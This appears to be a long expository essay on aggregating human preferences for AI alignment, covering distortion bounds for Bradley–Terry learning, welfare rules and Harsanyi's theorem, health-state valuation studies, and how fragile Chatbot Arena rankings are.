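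Developers usually have only one answer from each of many anonymous people, and the method fails on such data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each person utilities u between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with η(u(X) − u(Y)) in place of the difference in scores. The parameter η measures how closely choices follow utilities. At η = 0, every choice is a coin toss. At η = 5, someone who values X at 1 and Y at 0 picks X 99.3% of the time.

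Take η = 5 and a population with a small, intense minority:

| Share of people | Value of X | Value of Y | Chance of picking X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 75% | 0 | 0.137 | 33.6% |
| Everyone, on average | 0.25 | 0.10 | 50% |

X is worth more than twice as much as Y on average, yet people split evenly between them. They would also split evenly if nobody cared either way, so no amount of such data could distinguish the two populations. The minority's utility gap between X and Y is about seven times the majority's, but it moves the chance of picking X only three times as far from 50%, because the response curve flattens near 100%. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the average difference in utility can be reliably inferred from pooled shares only if the curve is a straight line.

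Some methods try to recover the strength of preferences from the noise anyway. Standard training uses one fixed sensitivity, a number like η, for every comparison. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a distribution of sensitivities learned from the data. This improved the overall alignment performance of a small open-weight model, Pythia-2.8B, by 11.2 points. But sensitivity isn't the same as how much an outcome matters to someone, because a decisive person with a mild preference can give the same answers as an indecisive person with a strong one. The method also uses the same score gap for all annotators and makes every sensitivity positive, so it can fit an even split only with a gap of zero. For the population in the table, it would give X and Y the same score.

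### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion is the ratio between the highest welfare any choice could have achieved and the welfare the rule achieved, in the worst case that fits the data. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost.

In the five-person example, suppose each person's best outcome is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. B's total is then 3, and A's could be anything from 2 to 5. A developer who picks A might get 2 when B would have given 3, a distortion of 1.5. A developer who picks B might get 3 when A would have given 5, a distortion of about 1.67. Picking A with probability 6/11 and B otherwise lowers the worst-case distortion to about 1.22, because neither mistake then happens every time.

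Gölz and colleagues work out the distortion over all possible populations, assuming unlimited data and one noisy comparison from each person. The best that any rule can guarantee is

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The maximal lottery, the random choice that no other outcome beats on average, achieves it exactly. Bradley–Terry learning, which picks the Borda winner in this idealized setting, does worse. Its distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the formula above, so it grows no faster than η².

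| η | Chance of picking an outcome worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. When η is small, everyone's choice probabilities fall on the middle of the curve, which is nearly straight, so the pooled shares track average utility. When η is very large, each answer reveals only which outcome the person prefers, as a ranking does. But with a small η, the developer needs many more comparisons to average out the noise.

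To see why no rule can do better, suppose there are 100 outcomes, one like X in the table and 99 like Y. Every pair splits evenly, so a rule can only pick at random. It will almost always pick an outcome with an average utility of about 0.10, when the best outcome has 0.25. If the majority's preference is even weaker, and the intense minority correspondingly smaller, the ratio of the best average utility to the one obtained approaches the 2.53 in the table.

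The proof that the lottery achieves this limit is also short. Whatever a person's utilities, her chance of preferring X to Y exceeds one half by at most

η × (u(X)/4 − ℓ × u(Y))

where 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its centre and ℓ is its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of η. The lottery wins at least half its comparisons with any outcome, including the one with the highest welfare. Averaging over everyone therefore gives

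0 ≤ (welfare of the lottery)/4 − ℓ × (highest possible welfare)

so the ratio of the two welfares is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula for the best guarantee. The Borda winner need not win half its comparisons with the best outcome. The proof for Borda has to go through the average outcome and use the inequality twice, which is where the square comes from.

Bradley–Terry learning does worse when there is a limit on how far training may move a language model from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, a, b and c. Most people like c best and a slightly more than b, but a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons that involve a or b are against c, and b beats c slightly more often than a does because of that minority. The original model almost never produces c, so the limit leaves only a and b as practical options, and training favours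 b. Distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with η, whereas a lottery computed under the same limit keeps its guarantee.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare real systems lose. Halpern and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Oko and colleagues with a more favourable subtitle, "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Sum, product and worst-off

Even with everyone's utilities in hand, a developer would still have to decide how to combine them. Compare an outcome that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. For two people, the three best-known rules give:

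| Rule | Everyone gets 2 | One gets 3, one gets 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Tie |
| Product | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Equal outcome |
| Worst-off | 2 | 1 | Equal outcome |

The product rule, also called Nash welfare, is equivalent to adding up the logarithms of the utilities. Doubling one person's utility therefore counts the same whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100, and the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes all three rules as values of a single inequality-aversion parameter, which is 0 for the sum, 1 for the product and infinite for the worst-off rule.

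Each rule has an awkward consequence. Under the sum, a few people with extremely strong preferences can outweigh everyone else, a problem that philosophers call fanaticism. Under the worst-off rule, a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweighs a huge benefit to a million people. The product falls between them, but its result depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. In the five-person example with A worth 0.1 to the three, A wins because its product is 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, while B's is 0 because two people value it at 0. If we add 1 to every utility, B wins by 8 to about 5.3, although the differences between outcomes are unchanged. Adding the same amount to everyone's utilities never changes which outcome has the higher sum.

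### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries over outcomes and has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- The collective ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking is indifferent too.

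Harsanyi proved that the collective ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + a constant

The weights can all be positive if the collective ranking also favours X over Y whenever someone prefers X and nobody prefers Y.

Under the third condition, two lotteries must rank equally if each person gets the same utility from both, so collective welfare can depend only on people's utilities. Under the first two conditions, mixing two lotteries half and half averages both each person's utility and collective welfare. Collective welfare must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, because only a weighted sum preserves averages in this way.

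The equal and unequal outcomes above show why the product and worst-off rules can't satisfy all three conditions. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people, Ann and Ben, gets 3 and which gets 1. Each expects 2, so each is indifferent between the toss and getting 2 for certain. By the third condition, the collective ranking must then rank the toss and the equal outcome equally. But both rules rank the equal outcome above either result of the toss, so by the independence axiom they must also rank it above the toss itself.

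In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to applying the axioms to collective choices. If Ann and Ben both need a treatment and there is only one dose, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ann. But if the dose is worth the same to each, a sum with equal weights rates giving it to Ann, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin as equally good. A common reply is that if Ann and Ben care about having a fair chance, their utilities should already include it. But then "Ann gets the dose" becomes two different outcomes, depending on how she got it, and a system would have to learn values for both.

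Amartya Sen and John Weymark also object that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles, which may not match how well their lives go. Suppose each person's utility is the logarithm of their well-being, because they dislike risk. Adding up utilities then gives the same ranking as multiplying well-being, so the theorem would support the product rule for well-being. Defenders answer that a person's attitude to gambles is the clearest evidence of how much better she thinks one outcome is than another, and that "amounts" of well-being mean little without a measure like this.

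The conditions are also hard to meet. Someone whose choices follow the Allais paradox has no utilities of the required kind. The argument assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people who argue about policy often disagree about probabilities as much as about values.

### Whose unit is it?

The theorem doesn't set the weights. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, so we can't tell from her choices which version is right. Giving everyone a weight of 1 is therefore meaningless until their utilities are measured in a common unit. If the three B-supporters value A at 0.1, B leads by 3 to 2.3 with equal weights, but A leads if one unit for an A-supporter is worth more than 1.35 units for a B-supporter.

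Some economists, most famously Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, concluded that comparing utilities between people is a value judgement that no observation can test. A natural reply is that we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we give up a seat to someone on crutches, and some of them are hard to doubt. Harsanyi thought we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He argued that an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the outcome with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, but concluded that people behind it would protect the worst-off, so we can't tell which rule is right from the thought experiment alone.

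The three rules require different comparisons between people. To use the sum, a developer has to compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses. The worst-off rule requires comparing their levels of utility. The product requires a zero point for each person but no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every outcome's product by ten and so doesn't change the ranking.

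Most methods assume a common scale without measuring it. A developer might rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which treats a patient whose survival depends on the outcome like someone who finds one option slightly more convenient. This can be defended as equal treatment, as in one person, one vote, but it discards the differences in how strongly people care, which the sum is supposed to count. The model used by Gölz and colleagues allows for people who hardly care about anything, but it also assumes that η is the same for everyone.

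### What people choose when they see the numbers

Moore and colleagues asked American adults which rule gives the better compromise. Participants saw three proposals from an imaginary health department and how much each would benefit three equally large groups. The benefits were lower costs, shorter waits, less travel or longer lives. One scenario listed these cuts, in dollars, to the average cost of a medical visit:

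| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

In the main set of scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants chose the product's proposal in 54% to 76% of responses, depending on which charts they saw, and the sum's in 11% to 18%. Guessing would have given 33% each. Support for the product was lowest among people who saw only numbers. When the rules agreed, this group chose the favoured proposal in just 42% of responses, so many of them may have struggled with the task. Support for the product was highest among people who saw only stacked bars, even though these display the sum as an area, which might have pushed people towards the sum.

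The product also did better than the worst-off rule and a version of the sum that penalizes inequality. This result conflicts with the idea that people simply want to help whoever has least. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which participants preferred maximizing the total to protecting the worst-off.

It is less clear that participants rejected adding up utilities. The table shows savings in dollars, and people may think that the second $50 off a bill matters less than the first. If the benefit grew with the square root of the saving, the sum would also favour proposal three, by 21.4 to 21.1. Participants also had to choose the "best compromise", which may have drawn them towards the middle option. Popular support is only one reason to adopt a rule, since the majority may be wrong about fairness.

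The choice of rule seems to matter much more in some applications than in others. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets and found that the two gave different results in 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of values for and against everyday actions, but in only 0.7% of cases in the Moral Machine data.

### What richer data could settle

Asking the three people one more question, whether they would rather have A for certain or a coin toss between B and C, would distinguish the two cases at the start of this section. The toss is worth 0.5 to them, so they will choose A if they value it at 0.9 and the toss if they value A at 0.1. Each answer compares A with that person's own best and worst outcomes, but it doesn't show whether her whole scale is larger or smaller than someone else's.

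Developers can also ask each person more than one question. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utilities are a weighted sum of features, with the weights again forming an arrow of length one, and that developers can find a pair of outcomes that differ in any direction they choose. Under these assumptions, however, one comparison per person is enough to find the outcome with the highest average utility.

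This is consistent with the result that pooled shares don't reveal average utility, because here the model assumes that everyone's arrow has the same length. Suppose each comparison tests a random direction, and each answer counts as a vote for that direction or its opposite. Over many questions, the average of one person's votes would point along her arrow, and its length would be the same for everyone. The average over a population then points along the average arrow, but the common scale comes from the model and not from the data.

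One comparison per person still can't show how much people differ. Suppose half of one population loves detailed answers and half hates them, while half of another loves warm answers and half hates them. Every question splits both populations evenly. A second question to the same person separates them:

- Would you prefer a plain answer, or one that is more detailed and warmer?
- Would you prefer a plain answer, or one that is more detailed but colder?

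People who care only about detail answer both questions the same way, while those who care only about warmth switch. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then use the product of people's utilities, or their average minus a penalty for inequality. One graded comparison per person is also enough if people answer only when their preference is stronger than a known threshold.

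Two comparisons help less when there are few outcomes. In the five-person example, we couldn't tell whether the three value A at 0.9 or 0.1 even from complete rankings. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem because their developer can ask about an unlimited number of other outcomes that differ by small degrees. A better rule may also be necessary, because Gölz and colleagues show that even with two or more comparisons per person, the limit of about η/2 still applies to any rule, such as Borda or maximal lotteries, that rarely picks an outcome that would lose a majority vote against every other. In the hardest cases, the outcome with the highest welfare is one that most people slightly dislike and a few care about enormously.

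Another option is to show people three answers and ask which is best. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that these questions reveal essentially the whole distribution of utilities in their model, if its structure meets certain conditions. The questions would distinguish two populations that give identical results when people compare answers in pairs. In the first, half the people rank the answers X–Y–Z and half rank them Z–Y–X, while in the second, all six rankings are equally common. Nobody in the first population would choose Y as the best of the three, but a third of the second would.

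Response times may be the easiest extra data to collect, because a website can record them without asking anything more. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. In this model, evidence for X or Y builds up as a random walk with an average drift v, the difference between the person's utilities for X and Y. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold, b for X or −b for Y. Strong preferences produce fast decisions. If we ignore the times, the chance of choosing X is the logistic function of 2bv, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

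In the population that split evenly between X and Y, η was 5, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.5. The model predicts an average decision time of about 2.5 units for the intense minority and 6.0 for everyone else. People who choose X would average 4.3 units and people who choose Y 6.0, so the more intense support for X shows up in the decision times.

Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the average utility difference. They count each choice of X as +1 and each choice of Y as −1, multiply each by a weight that depends on response time, and average the results. They prove that with the right weights the estimate is correct on average for any mix of preferences, even with one choice per anonymous person. The weights depend on b, which they estimate mainly from the fastest responses. On simulated data and on real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later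 ones, the method did about as well as one given b in advance. When estimates used choices alone, their error stopped shrinking at a certain level, however much data there was.

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, but a cautious person who needs more evidence will answer slowly even when she cares a lot. Reading time also complicates the method, because someone may need a minute to read two long chatbot answers and a second to choose between them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but they didn't test the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, and standard datasets of such comparisons don't yet include response times.

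Some conflicts disappear if the system can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common types of user and two answers, each worth 1 to one type and 0 to the other. Either answer, or any lottery between the two, has an average utility of 0.5. Giving each type its own answer achieves 1 without anyone having to decide which type cares more.

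Their algorithm learns from one comparison per user and extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. For a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, the distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same lottery. But the old limit applies if a user's group is uninformative about her preferences, and it always applies to decisions that have a single outcome for everybody, such as where to build a hospital.

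## How far do real rankings move when the analyst's choices change?

Most of the reversals so far came from small, constructed examples. Health valuation shows how often reversals happen in practice, because health economists have published many analyses of the same answers. The results help decide which treatments patients get.

### Trading years of life for health

These studies use the time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a state of illness. Suppose someone finds ten years in severe pain just as good as six years in full health. Her value for severe pain is then 6/10 = 0.6, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

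Some people would rather die now than spend ten years in a given health state. For them, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in that state. If a person judges this twenty-year life to be only as good as five years in full health, the state's value is (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1.

The states usually come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do something. A five-digit code describes each state, so 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst state. There are 3,125 states, too many to ask about them all. In *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), 996 adults in England valued ten states each. Together they covered 86 states, and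 a statistical model estimated values for the rest. Each person also chose the better state in each of seven pairs.

Time trade-off answers can contradict the descriptions of the states by giving a higher value to a state that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Such mistakes are easier to identify than mistakes in most value learning, where an odd answer may reflect an unusual value. The seven pairs couldn't reveal them because the researchers left out every pair in which one state was at least as good as the other on all five dimensions.

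Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *New methods for modelling EQ-5D-5L value sets*, excluded the time trade-off answers of 84 people. Of these, 23 had given all ten states the same value, and 61 had valued the worst state no lower than the mildest one they saw. The average answers of the remaining 912 people still contained contradictions. State 25122 averaged 0.52 and state 25222 averaged 0.59, although the second differs only by adding slight problems with usual activities. With 107 answers for each state, this gap could easily be chance. The final model reverses the order, giving 25122 a value of about 0.60 and 25222 about 0.55, because it estimates the effect of slight problems with usual activities from all the answers, not just those about these two states.

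### One set of answers, many models

The models of the time trade-off answers start from 1 and subtract an amount for each health problem, but they differ in how many separate amounts they use. The simplest has five numbers, one for each dimension, and assumes that extreme problems are exactly four times as bad as slight ones. A model with nine numbers drops that assumption but keeps the steps between levels proportionally the same on every dimension. The most flexible has 20 numbers, one for each level of each dimension above "no problems". Feng and colleagues fitted these models to the time trade-off answers, to the choices between pairs, and to both together.

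They also had to interpret answers at the ends of the scale. They read −1 as "−1 or less", because someone who gave that answer might have gone lower if the task had allowed it, and 1 as "1 or more", to allow for errors that the scale cuts off. They also read 0 as "0 or less" for the 150 people who had used it as their lowest value more than once, usually including for the worst state. Otherwise, an improvement from the worst state to a milder one would have no value.

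| Analysis | Value of the worst state | Value of 11211, one of the mildest |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen model | −0.285 | 0.950 |
| Nobody excluded | −0.189 | 0.949 |
| Answers of −1 taken literally | −0.217 | 0.950 |
| Answers of 1 taken literally | −0.277 | 0.940 |
| Answers of 0 taken literally | −0.147 | 0.948 |
| All three taken literally | −0.110 | 0.938 |

The mild state's value hardly changes, but the worst state's value depends heavily on decisions that the respondents never saw. The single decision with the largest effect is how to read the zeros, and the reading used here is debatable. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the respondents who gave zeros don't believe any health state can be worse than being dead. If so, their zeros are already their considered view, and the model replaces them with negative values that these respondents would reject.

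The order of the states is much steadier. Feng and colleagues list the numbers for 21 fitted models, and 20 of these give the same order for the five states that have the worst level on one dimension and no problems on the others. Extreme pain is the worst, followed by extreme anxiety or depression, being unable to walk about, being unable to wash or dress, and being unable to do usual activities. Only the five-number model of the time trade-off answers differs, swapping the last two. The difference between those two states is small compared with the uncertainty in that model, so the swap isn't strong evidence about which one people consider worse.

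Changing the form of the question can also reverse the order of two health problems. In the 20-number model of the time trade-off answers, severe anxiety or depression is worse than being unable to walk about (0.313 versus 0.246). In the model of choices between pairs, being unable to walk about is slightly worse. When the researchers combined both kinds of answer, severe anxiety or depression was worse, as in the time trade-off. People may give different answers because the time trade-off asks about ten years of life, while the choices between pairs mention no length of time.

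### A stable order of states can still change the choice of treatment

Health economists use the values to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state valued at 0.5 counts as half. Suppose one treatment takes a patient from the worst state to full health for ten years, and another gives a different patient 12 extra years in full health. With the chosen model, the first treatment gains 10 × (1 + 0.285) = 12.85 QALYs and ranks above the second. If nobody is excluded, it gains 11.89 and ranks below, even though the same state is worst in both analyses.

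The chosen average also hides a large disagreement. The final model sorts people into three groups that subtract the same things in the same proportions, but multiply them by different amounts:

| Share of people | Multiplier | Implied value of the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 39% | 2.09 | −0.24 |
| 28% | 3.63 | −1.16 |

The last value is lower than any answer the task allowed because the model treats −1 as "−1 or less". The average of −0.285 is close to the middle group's value and far from the other two. All three groups rank every state in the same order because the model gives each group one multiplier for all health problems. The model therefore can't represent a population in which some people mind pain more than anxiety and others mind anxiety more.

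The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments offer value for money to England's health service, had to decide whether to use these values or an older set. The older set was for a three-level version of the questionnaire and was based on answers from the early 1990s. Devlin and colleagues report that its worst state had a value of −0.594 and that over a third of its states were valued as worse than being dead, compared with 5.1% in the new English set. They concluded that QALY gains from treating very poor health may previously have been overestimated.

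NICE issued a position statement in August 2017, the month the English studies appeared, according to *NICE issues position statement on EQ-5D-5L valuation set* (2017). The Office of Health Economics (OHE), where several of the English study's researchers worked, reports that NICE did not recommend the new value set. NICE asked companies to keep converting five-level answers into values from the older set. This kept decisions comparable with earlier ones, but the values given to answers on the new questionnaire then depended on the preferences of people interviewed a generation ago. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom* (2026), from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, calls such conversion methodologically inferior to valuing the new states directly.

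A separate study by Rowen and colleagues has since produced a value set for the whole UK. Walker's *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK* reports that it came out on 24 March 2026. NICE argued in its consultation that the old values probably don't reflect current preferences, because the population, healthcare and public awareness of health have all changed. It also cited research from other countries in which newer value sets differed substantially from older ones. Replacing the old set took nine years, and *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, from ABPI, the trade association for Britain's drug companies, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it will adopt the five-level set.

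### Seven ways to exclude people

Fabry disease is a rare inherited condition that can damage the kidneys, heart and nerves. In *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, Hughes, Lenny and colleagues (2023) used an online time trade-off to measure how 1,175 people in the UK valued nine descriptions of life with the disease.

| State | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.465 | 0.600 |
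| Stroke | 0.385 | 0.500 |
| Heart disease | 0.278 | 0.500 |
| Moderate Fabry disease | 0.203 | 0.425 |
| Severe Fabry disease | 0.156 | 0.350 |
| Kidney failure | 0.119 | 0.275 |
| Severe disease and stroke | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| Severe disease and heart disease | 0.081 | 0.000 |
| Severe disease and kidney failure | 0.033 | 0.000 |

Aggregating by the mean or the median produces the same order here, except that the median leaves two pairs tied. But the values differ a lot. The median for moderate Fabry disease is more than twice the mean, because a minority of very low answers pulls the mean down.

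Hughes and colleagues then repeated the analysis under seven rules for excluding people, such as those who finished too fast, gave every state the same value, or didn't rate pain as the mildest state. The values changed, and in most of the seven analyses some states fell below zero. But the averages stayed in the same logical order, with pain rated better than moderate disease, moderate disease better than severe disease, and each complication better than the same complication combined with severe disease.

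This result is less impressive than it sounds. The pattern fixes the order of only six of the 36 pairs of states, and in all six the descriptions already imply which state is better. Some of the exclusions also had little or no chance of changing the order. Everyone valued all nine states, so removing a person who gave them all the same value lowers every total by the same amount and can't change the order of the averages. Removing everyone who didn't rate pain as the mildest state practically guarantees that pain stays at the top.

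Pairs like heart disease and stroke are harder because their descriptions don't imply that either is worse. In the Fabry study, stroke had the higher average, 0.385 to 0.278, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. An earlier study by Matza and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.57 for chronic heart failure and 0.52 for stroke. Hughes and colleagues used descriptions from that earlier study but shortened them, changed some of the wording and moved the task online. They say they can't identify the cause of the difference but think these changes may have contributed. If so, a small change in how a study describes outcomes can reverse the order of two outcomes, which exclusion rules often don't do.

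### Who or what causes the contradictions

Excluding contradictory answers is easier to defend if they come from careless respondents. Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues looked for the causes of such answers in interviews with 1,296 people in five Chinese cities (*Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, 2017). They found at least one logical contradiction in 44% of the interviews, though only 74 people had contradictions that the study defined as severe.

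Some of the contradictions were due to the interviewers. After adjusting for other factors, people who spoke to one particular interviewer, out of 20, had about seven times the relative risk of severe contradictions as people who spoke to a typical one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28. Contradictions also became less common as interviewers gained experience, and slight ones were rarer when people spent longer on a practice question about using a wheelchair. Men were more likely than women to contradict themselves severely. Age made no clear difference, although earlier studies had found more contradictions among older and less educated people.

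These are associations, and nobody randomly assigned people to interviewers across the five cities. Still, they suggest that contradictions don't depend on the respondent alone. A study that removes contradictory answers may remove people who got a poor explanation. It may also remove more men than women, which would shift the average towards women's preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar effect in harm ratings, where the least consistent annotators were also more permissive.

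Contradictions can be much more common without an interviewer. In *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, Ruzsa, Rencz and Brodszky (2022) ran an online survey in Hungary that asked each person to value five health states describing the effects of skin disease. One fifth of the valuations took five seconds or less. Among people whose answers varied at all, nearly half valued some state below the worst possible one. The researchers thought requiring full consistency was too strict, so they tried a range of cut-offs for speed and contradictions and chose a combination that allowed small reversals. A further check for uninformative answers then removed everyone who still had a reversal.

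Screening cut the sample from 2,001 people to 842. Of those 842, 317 had refused to give up any time in any state, so every state was worth 1 to them. The English study excluded people who gave all their states the same value, but Ruzsa and colleagues kept this group when they calculated the final values, because they considered unwillingness to shorten one's life a real preference. With a simple average, including this group would raise a state worth 0.5 to everyone else to about 0.69. The order of the states wouldn't change, but every treatment for skin disease would gain fewer QALYs and could rank below treatments for other diseases.

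They also tried seven types of regression model. Even after heavy screening, the one they chose explained less than 14% of the variation in the answers, so the description of a state poorly predicts a particular person's answer.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings of language models raise the same questions with far more data. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss, and ranks the language models by the resulting scores.

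Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, wanted to know how few votes they could remove to change the leader. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and find the gap between two closely ranked models.
2. Estimate how much that gap would change if each vote counted slightly less.
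3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead.
4. Fit the scores again without them and check whether the order has changed.

Surprising votes tend to have the most influence because a vote's pull on a model's score depends on the difference between the result and the predicted chance of that result. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss pulls its score down by 0.95 units, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. The method's last step refits the scores exactly, so any change it reports is real. But the method can miss changes, so finding none doesn't prove that a ranking is stable.

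In the five-person example, A leads B in the fitted scores, and two of the five people prefer A to B. Removing one of those two votes leaves A and B tied, and removing both puts B ahead.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed the leader from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. These models are now old, but the leaderboards that replaced this one also rank models with similar scores.

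| Dataset | Judges | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
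| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, had the most stable of the language model rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it used expert judges and well-designed questions. But MT-bench was also fairly stable in their results when a language model judged the answers, which casts some doubt on the importance of the experts. The questions may matter more, or GPT-4 may have been further ahead of its closest rival. MT-bench compared only six models, and they found that rankings are more fragile when the top scores are closer together.

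The basketball result also suggests that a fragile first place can mean that two candidates are almost equal rather than that the data are bad. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games was enough to change the leading team, even though game results are not careless votes.

The test is also deliberately severe, because it uses the final ranking to pick the most damaging votes to remove. No ordinary accident would remove exactly those two. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes 100 times, the leader stayed the same in 77% of the trials. With a random 0.1% removed, it stayed the same in 97%. On every other dataset, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials with a random 1% removed.

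Confidence intervals provide some protection. When models with overlapping intervals share a rank, it took 29 votes to change the set of leaders on Chatbot Arena, still only 0.05% of the total. The worst-case test measures how much the result depends on a few votes, whereas intervals show how much scores would vary in a new sample collected the same way. Neither would detect a flaw that affects most votes, such as a general preference for long answers.

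Other changes to the votes can affect rankings more than removing votes does. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of the votes with arbitrary ones moved two models by up to five ranks. They also cite another study, which found that a few hundred deliberately false votes, out of about 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of the leaderboard.

### Changing the aggregation rule during training

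In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki varied the aggregation rule instead of removing votes, training a language model on the same preferences under several rules. The training was federated, so each group kept its own data and sent only reward scores to a central server. The groups were countries in a large international opinion survey. The model, Google's small Gemma 2B, had to predict how people would rank the possible answers to a survey question.

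After each round, every group scored the language model's predictions. The server combined the scores into one reward by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly. The results below come from training in which each score, from 0 to 1, measured how many answers the model put in the same position as the group did, with top positions counting more.

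| Rule | Average score over groups | Score of the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule did best for the worst-served group, with a score of 0.61, but in their table 0.61 is the average over all groups. For the worst-served group, the plain average rule did slightly better than the adaptive rule, and rewarding the lowest score did worst, even though it should protect that group most directly. Without error bars, it is hard to tell whether these small gaps mean anything.

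Which aggregation rule came first also depended on what the groups rewarded. When they rewarded agreement over pairs of answers, or gave credit only for an exactly correct ranking, the highest-score rule had the best average on the same 0-to-1 measure.

The adaptive rule often can't differ from a plain average, because it is designed to switch to one whenever the groups' scores are similar enough. The two rules have identical results on several measures. The survey may also be a weak test of the rules, since Srewa and colleagues note that its groups may agree more than groups would on other subjects. They also used only one small model and multiple-choice questions. A comparison of aggregation rules needs groups that disagree enough for the rules to recommend different answers.

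### A procedure for testing a ranking

Most of these studies varied one choice at a time, which can miss the effect of combining changes. In the English health data, taking the answers of −1, 1 and 0 literally, one at a time, raised the value of the worst state by 0.068, 0.008 and 0.138 respectively. These increases add up to 0.214, but making all three changes together raised the value by 0.175.

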